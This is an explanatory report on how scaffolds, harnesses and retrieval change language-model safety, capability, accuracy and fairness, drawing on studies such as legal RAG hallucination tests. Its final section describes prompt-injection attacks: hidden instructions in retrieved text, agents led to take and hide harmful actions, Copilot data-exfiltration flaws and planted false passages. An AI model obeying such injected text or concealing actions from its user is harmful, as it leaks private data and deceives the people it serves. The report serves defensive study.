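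The same caution applies to Gringras's finding that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, which a vendor might quote in its defence. The percentage is low because the effects of scaffolds differ by model and benchmark and partly cancel out. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffold. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score would rank the models. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88, which is far too uncertain to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

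Safety therefore has to be tested for each combination of model, prompts, tools and control code. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a model trained inside one scaffold may misbehave in another. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions, the tools or the order of steps changes. They also advise testing the bare model alongside the agent to distinguish the model's own weaknesses from those the scaffold introduced.

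### How errors add up

A chain can also fail without any change in the model's willingness to cause harm, simply because it has more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose a chain has five steps, each is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent of one another. If a single error spoils the result, the chance of failure is:

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

A chain of 20 steps that are each 98% reliable would fail about 33% of the time. This assumes that each step is no more reliable than a single call that does the whole task. If splitting the task made the steps easier and raised their reliability to 99.8%, a five-step chain would fail about 1% of the time, compared with 2% for the single call.

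*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones, so errors in a chain are not always independent. Telling the model to check its work did not fully solve this. Removing older steps from the input helped, but that works only if later steps do not need them. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when models used a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering.

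Checking each step can reverse the accumulation of errors under the right conditions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes more than a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call, containing only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability:

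$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If *p* = 98% and the winning answer must lead by two votes, each step becomes 99.96% reliable. A five-step chain then fails about 0.2% of the time instead of 9.6%, but needs roughly twice as many calls. Meyerson and colleagues used this method to complete the whole puzzle without an error.

Voting among sampled answers works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and the samples do not all share the same mistake. It also requires a way to tell when two answers match, which is easier for a puzzle move than for a draft letter. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers to reduce shared mistakes, on the grounds that formatting errors often accompany faulty reasoning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, majority voting barely improved the results of Gemma 3 12B, a small model.

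Using several agents on a task does not remove the need to check their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. Teams that only joined their members' outputs tended to pass on more errors than teams with a coordinator that checked them. The paper gives these teams "error amplification" figures of 17.2 and 4.4 respectively, but those figures measure extra work caused by failed coordination. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, even teams with a coordinator succeeded about half as often as a single agent.

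A checker can also make things worse by "correcting" answers that were right, as the critic did on bias questions. Suppose it repairs 90% of the errors in a step that is 98% reliable, but spoils 3% of the correct answers. The error rate then rises from 2% to 3.1%:

$$0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 3.14\%$$

If the bank's model misreads €50,000 in a customer's email as €500,000, a second call asking the same model to reread the email might repeat the error. A line of code that compares the figure with the amount on the customer's application form would catch it.

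## Can these layers make the same model more capable?

A scaffold can raise a model's score on a task by more than switching to a larger model would, even though the weights stay the same. This matters for regulation because some rules, such as the EU's test for modified models, depend on whether a model's capabilities have changed significantly. In principle, a company could cause such a change without training anything.

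### Harnesses that one model builds for another

Recent papers often call a scaffold a harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong "builder" models write harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Many questions depend on whether a character noticed a change. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers and could put any prompts or code around the weaker model. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions.

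The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over harnesses from five builders:

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With harness | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.871 |

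The best single harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 0.912. It corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 right ones wrong. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a harness, so a good harness improved the score more here than switching to the larger model.

All 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini forced its answers into a fixed format, and 54 detected which test a question came from and switched instructions to match. In 31 of them, code worked out some of the answers without the model. Where the researchers could trace the source of each answer, code or fixed rules had supplied about 94% of the answers on BigToM and 36% on MuMA-ToM. One harness, written by Claude Opus 4.7, answered practically every question with code or fixed rules, so its score of 0.879 measures Opus's code and has almost nothing to do with GPT-5.4-mini.

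Qian and colleagues conclude that harnesses mainly recover ability that a model has but fails to use, because the gains were largest where the model had scored worst. That pattern is weak evidence, since a model that already scores 0.98 has almost no room to improve. Also, when a harness's code answers without the model, the gain doesn't come from the model's weights. Some of the low starting scores may reflect the answer format or the wording of the questions. Questions in BigToM and MMToM-QA have two options, so guessing would score about 0.5, and GPT-5.4-mini did no better than that on either.

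Harnesses lowered the stronger model's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, including at least one test for every builder. The extra rules and prompts probably disrupted answers that were already right. None of the 20 matching combinations lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score.

### Gains from a prompt alone

*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested a prompt that tells the model, before it answers, to compare what it already knows with what a document establishes. The test used FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions that a model must answer from a supplied document.

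| Model | Standard prompt | New prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 85.3% | +11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 93.3% | +5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7% | 81.3% | +2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 74.0% | −0.3 |

Each figure is based on only 100 questions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The largest gain, GPT-4o's, is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the model's unaided score on 100 questions as 78%, which would cut the gain to about 7 points. Three of the four models also served as judges, and the authors' company uses this kind of prompt in its own products.

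A larger test on 500 questions measured the effects of prompting and retraining separately. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, initially scored 55.0%. The prompt alone raised the score to 58.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant, and retraining alone left it at 55.0%. Together they raised it to 72.7%. A vendor with such a product could not credit the gain to its prompts alone, and it would also have changed the model's weights.

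### Does a scaffold add ability or only bring it out?

One view is that the weights set a ceiling and a scaffold only helps a system get closer to it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this argument in mathematical form for coding agents that revise their own work. Suppose that the quality of the work starts at V₀ and that weights *W* allow a maximum quality of V*(*W*). If round *t* of revision adds a gain of ηₜ, then:

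$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le V^*(W) - V_0$$

If quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, total future gains cannot exceed 0.3, so gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The paper argues that an agent may extend what it can reach by rewriting its own tools and tests, so it may improve unevenly on the way to the ceiling. It does not conclude that frozen weights make a system safe. Developers mostly schedule new safety assessments around training, so they could miss changes to a scaffold between assessments.

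The mathematical argument assumes that a new scaffold can extend what the system can reach, and that no scaffold *the model itself can construct* will take it past the ceiling. The second assumption does not cover many commercial products, whose scaffolds come from human developers or stronger models, so the argument does not limit what others can build around a model. In the theory-of-mind study, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.681 with harnesses it had written for itself and 0.875 with those written by GPT-5.5.

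The paper's data show improvement levelling off but do not establish the cause. On 55 bug-fixing tasks, Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over successive rounds of revision. Solved tasks cannot improve further, so part of that decline would occur even if the model's ability had no ceiling. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall over time, but 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show the same pattern. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, a decisive experiment that would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and check whether the system solves tasks it had previously failed in many attempts.

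A study from October 2026 comes close to that experiment. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had Claude Opus 5 improve the harnesses of smaller models, then ran every task up to 128 times. If a harness makes a model succeed more often on tasks it already solved occasionally, they call the gain elicitation. If the model solves tasks on which it had never succeeded, they call it expansion. Repeated attempts matter because, if a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

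$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task 1% of the time has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries.

On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case, a better harness mostly drew out ability the model already had. It raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, by 25.1 points, of which 21.0 came from tasks the model had already solved at least once with the old harness. The number of tasks it solved within 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56 out of 100. The larger GPT-OSS-120B, using the old harness, scored 16 points lower on single attempts than GPT-OSS-20B with the better harness, but it solved 60 tasks within 64 attempts.

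Retrieval produced a clear case of expansion on a question that required the model to look up a film's producer. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new one searched for a name that had come up in the first step. It found the page in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122. Even with such gains, the small model solved fewer hard questions than a larger one. Within 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of the hard questions with the old harness and at most 73.2% with the new ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the old harness.

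The objection that regulators have no use for this distinction is right for anyone who asks once, because a better answer affects that person in the same way wherever the ability came from. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 50% makes a rare result routine, even if the harness only draws out an ability the model already had. The distinction matters more for someone who can easily retry and recognise a correct answer. At a 1% success rate, 500 attempts give that person a 99% chance of at least one success, so a better harness mainly saves effort unless it also makes new tasks possible. Safety testers can use the distinction to decide how many attempts to allow, but it gives a vendor little reason to disregard the gain.

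Regulatory thresholds based only on the computing power used in training would miss both kinds of gain. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that these thresholds do not cover inference, the computation done when people use a model.

### Compared with retraining or a newer model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. They drew these figures from other papers without running experiments, and several of the enhancements involved fine-tuning, which means training the model further.

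*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing prompt changes with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn higher scores. The software runs a chain, has a model study the failures, rewrites the prompts and keeps the versions that do better. With Qwen3 8B, the rewritten prompts beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average over six tasks and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. A company could thus get a larger improvement without changing the weights. The result covers one small model and one training method, so it does not establish that prompts generally beat fine-tuning.

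Several studies from 2026 compare the effect of changing the scaffold with that of changing the model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, differences between models explained 81% of the variation in ability, scaffolds explained 14%, and particular pairings of the two explained 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be from 2% to 39%, but a second benchmark with more data gave a similar split of 88% for models, 8% for scaffolds and 4% for pairings.

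In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three commercial or open-source coding harnesses, and repeated some runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. There were exceptions. On a larger set of tasks, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model, a deficit linked to answers that hit a length limit. On the hard tasks, it scored 14 points higher than one of the others with a DeepSeek model.

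By contrast, a small experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that changing the harness moved scores more than changing the model did. With the harness fixed, changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. In six of nine comparisons, switching harnesses reversed which of two models scored higher. The experiment deliberately used very different harnesses, whereas the finished products in Liu and Han's study all let the model read and edit files.

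Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each study compares. Swapping one mature coding harness for another may change little, but a bare model cannot open a software project or run its tests. These studies don't measure the effect of adding a harness to a bare model, which is the relevant change when a vendor builds a product on one. The effect of switching harnesses also varies between models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that stronger models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success, but not on the share of tasks they completed in full.

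### A three-step chain and an elaborate harness

The bank's email chain makes three fixed calls and has little in common with the harnesses in the theory-of-mind study. The harnesses Opus wrote were typically 500 to 1,300 lines of code, and Opus tuned them on questions with known answers. The prompt-only results, which range from no gain to about 12 points, are a better guide to what the bank might gain.

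Any gain may also be limited to the task the developers built the chain for. Kim and colleagues used a harness tuned on medical, legal and chemical tasks to classify bank customers' queries. The share of queries it solved within 64 attempts was 11 percentage points lower than with a plain harness. For example, one customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States. The harness selected a template that allowed several labels, which had suited criminal cases with several charges, and the model gave two labels when only one was correct.

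The bank's database layer gives the model an ability that no prompt could, but that ability is narrow and has little potential for large-scale harm. A narrow gain can matter much more in a dangerous field. Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals.

A simple chain can also grow into an elaborate harness in small steps. The bank's developers might let the model choose its own next call, then run code, then save the tools it writes and reuse them. Each step could extend what the assistant can do.

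## Do answers based on retrieved documents become more accurate and fairer?

Companies usually add retrieval to make answers more accurate, and it reduces some kinds of error. A model's built-in knowledge ends with its training, so it cannot include a lending rule that the bank changed last week. Retrieval can put the new rule in the prompt. It also gives the reader a source to check, and the model no longer has to fill gaps with plausible guesses. When a model presents a false guess as fact, it is called a hallucination.

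### The same models with and without a rulebook

In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on questions about the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. They chose small models because many banks cannot send confidential questions to an outside company and have to run a model on their own hardware. Each model answered first from memory and then with up to ten retrieved passages.

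Software compared all the answers with the retrieved passages, including the answers from memory. It measured how well the passages supported the answer, how far the answer contradicted them, and what share of the obligations in the passages the answer covered. The combined score is:

$$\frac{\text{support} - \text{contradiction} + \text{coverage} + 1}{3}$$

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B from memory | With passages | Teuken-7B from memory | With passages |
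|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.883 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.944 |
| Contradiction | 0.081 | 0.189 | 0.096 | 0.256 |
| Obligations covered | 0.169 | 0.301 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Combined score | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.662 | 0.673 |

With retrieval, Qwen covered 30% of the obligations instead of 17%, but its combined score rose by only 0.011 because contradictions increased too. Without retrieval, its answers were vague and so contained little that could contradict a rule. The researchers read these answers and found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. They concluded that the main benefit of retrieval in their system was letting readers trace an answer to a specific rule.

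The score therefore understates what retrieval contributed. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is right, because an answer that faithfully repeats the wrong passage scores well. The tests without retrieval covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, while the tests with retrieval covered 150 for each model.

### Where retrieval fails

Errors can arise at every step between the document collection and the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found examples of most of these errors in three commercial legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

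The collection may not contain the answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not court decisions or statutes, and it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the test questions. Reporting that nothing was found is a fairly safe way to fail, but a search that ranks passages by similarity can always return the closest ones, even if none is relevant. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real opinion by another judge in a case where the plaintiff's surname was Luther.

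A search sometimes misses the right passage even when the collection contains it. The best search that Deußer and colleagues built left the right rulebook passage out of its top ten results 22.6% of the time, compared with 32% for BM25 keyword search alone. Rulebooks are hard to search because different chapters often use nearly the same wording for rules with different scopes or exemptions. In law, a searcher may also need to work out the legal issue before knowing what to look for. When a test question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence.

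A passage can match the question well and still be out of date, so retrieval keeps answers current only if someone maintains the collection. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned the "undue burden" test for abortion laws. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI still presented the test as current law and cited a real case that described it. No court had overturned the cited case itself, so Lexis+ AI marked it with a positive symbol. The bank would have a similar problem if it added a new lending policy to its index without removing the old one.

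Retrieval may also give the model the right passage along with others that only look relevant. Magesh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such distracting passages made answers worse. Deußer and colleagues discarded low-scoring passages and tried to rank the best ones first, because they expected the first passages to influence the answer most. Adding keyword search to their trained search model mainly improved the ranking. The share of right passages in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 77.4%, while the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and so on, rose from 0.518 to 0.594.

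The model can misread a passage even when the right one is in its prompt. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's promise to players of the game Second Life as a court's ruling. Court opinions often describe arguments that the judges go on to reject, so a model that takes a sentence out of context can report the opposite of what the court decided.

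Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, and estimated how often each cause contributed:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
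| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

An answer can have several causes, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The causes listed are informed guesses, because the companies do not disclose exactly which text reaches the model. They suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

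### Real citations that do not support the answer

Checking that a cited document exists is easy to automate, but checking that it supports the sentence citing it requires reading both. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with the correct statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or misgrounded.

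Vendors have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promises "not perfection" but linked citations that are free of hallucinations. If that means only that every link leads to a real document, a tool could meet the standard by citing the same famous case in every answer. Computer scientists often call answers "grounded" if they match the retrieved passages, even if those passages come from the wrong jurisdiction. Buyers therefore need to know which definition a vendor's score is based on.

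Adding citations after the text is written can make the problem worse. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool did this and left out cases that its database marked as overruled. Some statements based on overruled cases appeared with no citation, which made them harder to check even though they were more likely to be false.

### Error rates and the vendors' reply

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the main tests. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. Between March and May 2024, they asked the three tools and GPT-4 without documents these questions. They graded the answers by hand, and a separate grader who had not seen their grades agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

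| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which fits the case for retrieval, but Ask Practical Law AI did so partly because it failed to answer some questions. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates were roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Among direct answers, neither Westlaw's tool nor Ask Practical Law AI was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

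The first version of the Stanford study did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called the study's comparison unfair because Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to compare with Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. When it later granted access, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

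Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company said the study included question types that it rarely or never saw in practice. LexisNexis also said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024).

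The objection about question types is partly valid. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test claims that retrieval had solved the problem, and they do not present their rates as averages for everyday use. But hallucinations were also common on the general research questions, so an unusual mix of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 42% and 90%. Thomson Reuters may also have defined accuracy differently, and its statement included neither the questions nor the grades. Even if 90% of answers were accurate, a lawyer would have to check every answer to find the errors.

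These rates are for products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests, so they can't be assumed to hold for current tools. But the underlying difficulties may persist. The system tested in the 2026 rulebook study still missed almost a quarter of the right passages, although it was experimental and used small models.

### Bias from vetted documents

Retrieval can also change how a model treats different groups of people. In *No Free Lunch* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), Hu, Wu and colleagues imagined three kinds of user. A user with low awareness of fairness uses someone else's document collection without checking it for bias. A user with medium awareness removes well-known biases, such as those about race and gender, but overlooks others. A user with high awareness checks for every kind of bias.

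To imitate these users, the researchers filled the collection with different shares of biased material from three datasets:

- Records of US students' reading scores. The biased version gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one.
- Short stories with questions from BBQ, the bias test that Gringras also used. Fair documents contained enough information to justify their answer, while biased ones filled a gap with a stereotype.
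- Dialogues about people from various groups, which software sorted by how toxic they were.

Retrieving unchecked documents greatly widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's predictions for girls and boys in the reading test. Without retrieval, the rates at which it predicted high scores for the two groups differed by 5.9 percentage points. The gap grew to 18.4 points when a fifth of the records were biased and to 45.2 when all were. It also grew to 11.9 points with the "clean" records, but those were the original data, so they still contained any real difference between girls' and boys' scores.

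Checking the documents for bias about only some groups did not reliably protect those groups. GPT-4o gave more biased answers about race when the collection contained biased stories about nationality or sexual orientation, even though the stories about race were fair. The pattern differed for GPT-4o mini, and answers in some categories became fairer.

The most surprising result concerns the careful user. The researchers compared answers to 1,046 BBQ questions:

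| Documents | Biased answers, GPT-4o | Biased answers, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 (21%) | 224 (21%) |
| Vetted | 330 (32%) | 354 (34%) |
| Unvetted | 360 (34%) | 340 (33%) |

Vetting the documents prevented only 30 of GPT-4o's 140 extra biased answers and none of GPT-4o mini's. Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text makes models more confident, so they answer "unknown" less often. In one example, a parent is deciding whether to lend a car to a child or to an elderly mother, and the question is who was reckless. The story gives no basis for choosing either of them. The answer was "not known" without retrieval, but "the mother" with vetted documents.

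The design probably exaggerates the effect. Every vetted BBQ document ended with a definite answer, and many closely resembled the test questions, so the models may have copied the pattern of choosing someone. Vetting checked only that the story justified its answer. One vetted document describes an obese student who, "as expected", was no help with a group project. A bank's policy documents are very different from these stories, so the experiment is better evidence that checking documents one by one can fail than of how much bias a typical product would add.

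Some remedies helped in the dialogue test. With a fully biased collection, an instruction to avoid prejudiced content and promote fairness halved GPT-4o's average toxicity score, from 0.044 to 0.022. Summarising the documents before they reached the model lowered it to 0.031. Filtering the collection with either of two standard moderation tools made little or no difference, with scores of 0.041 and 0.044.

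### Errors removed and errors added

For the bank, retrieval can prevent errors that occur because the model never received the lending policy. But it can introduce errors if the search returns a superseded policy or misses an exception, or if the model misreads a clause. The fairness experiments also point to a risk that the model will choose an answer when it should say that it does not know.

A loan officer can at least trace many of these errors to a passage, which is impossible when the model answers without retrieval. Thomson Reuters argues that its customers can usually spot inaccurate answers quickly by following the references. Magesh and colleagues point out that a proper check means opening each source, reading it, confirming it still applies and comparing it with the answer. Doing this for every statement takes much of the time the tool was meant to save.

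## How can retrieved text mislead the model or expose private data?

A language model receives instructions and data, such as retrieved passages, as one continuous text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. If a retrieved passage contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may obey it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

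SQL injection is a similar problem in ordinary software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and careless code passes them to the database as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, because even if developers mark where the documents begin and end, the marks are only more text for the model to interpret. For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

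A bare chatbot receives only what its developer and user enter, so a stranger's instructions reach it only if the user pastes them in. Retrieval routinely adds strangers' text to the model's prompt. For example, if the bank indexes incoming email, anyone who knows an officer's address can get text into the prompt.

Retrieval adds two other risks: the model can repeat a false document that someone planted in the bank's files, or reveal a private one. An unconnected model can do neither because it doesn't receive those documents. With or without retrieval, a model may have learned other false or private material in training.

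### Instructions hidden in documents

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested hidden instructions in plain RAG with 11 models and 11 datasets. The experiment added one malicious text to each document collection, instructing the model to answer "Yes" to every question. An attack counted as successful only if the model had not answered "Yes" with the clean collection. Once the search had put the text into the prompt, nearly every model followed the instruction, whatever its size or training. The hard part for the attacker was getting the text retrieved. Without a passage written for that purpose, the search never retrieved the text and the attack never worked.

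Recent commercial models resisted attacks much better in a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of an email, web page or file that an agent would read while working for someone else. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. In one, the attacker used a fake marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

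In the competition, 8,648 of 271,588 attack attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. The competition tested agents with tools, which differ from systems that only retrieve text and answer.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because the attacks had different goals. Answering "Yes" is harmless, but a model may recognise a concealed harmful action as suspicious. The competition's rate also includes every failed draft, whereas the RAG experiment used a text its designers had already developed.

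Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. The participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, but could also send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 would work. This figure is only a rough guide, because a message that fails once may fail every time. In the competition, however, the number of successes did keep rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

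The best-known case in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. The firm Aim Security discovered it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An attacker only had to send an email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot for something, Copilot could retrieve that email alongside private material, and the email's hidden instructions made Copilot pass some of that material to the attacker.

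Microsoft describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, according to the vulnerability record reproduced in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it.

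Researchers found other routes after that fix. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw that exposed company files and authentication codes. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, again without a click. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and that the researchers who found them knew of no real attacks. Other vendors have the same problem. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows internal project tickets and documents arriving in an attacker's logs, even though the organisation had restricted the assistant's web search.

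These were all demonstrations by security researchers, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often criminals use them. At least one company, Alibaba Cloud, has used prompt injection in practice. It had been prompting AI agents for local data and the agents' operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company has said it will stop.

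### False documents

An attacker can also mislead a model by planting a document that contains false information but no instructions. The attacker needs some way to add text to the collection, such as editing a wiki page or uploading a file to a shared folder.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how much the surrounding system affects this. Four systems used the same model, GPT-5-mini, and the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages to answer 921 factual questions:

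- The basic system retrieved ten passages and answered in one call.
- The agent chose its own searches and could search again.
- The debate system gave each of ten passages to a separate call, let the calls respond to one another, and had a final call settle the answer.
- The recursive system had the model write code to sift through every passage on the topic, typically about 2,600, and make further calls on parts of them.

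For each question, Korn added one passage that supported a particular wrong answer. In one version, the passage only stated the wrong answer in an encyclopedic tone. In the other version, the passage was easy for the search to find and also described sources with the right answer as out of date. The last two columns below show how often the passage misled each system, counting only questions that the system had answered correctly without it.

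| System | Accuracy without false passage | Misled by plain false passage | Misled by passage written to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The search missed the plain passage about 38% of the time, which was often the only reason the passage didn't mislead the basic system. When the search did find it, the system gave the wrong answer to 49.3% of the questions. The system rarely warned the reader that its sources disagreed.

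Changing the system's design while keeping the weights fixed cut the stronger attack's success rate from 82% to 24%. Korn could not determine how much of the recursive system's advantage came from better reasoning and how much from dilution, because the false passage in that system competed with thousands of others instead of nine. The debate system's results are hard to interpret because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without a false passage. Korn suspects that differences from the original design contributed to this.

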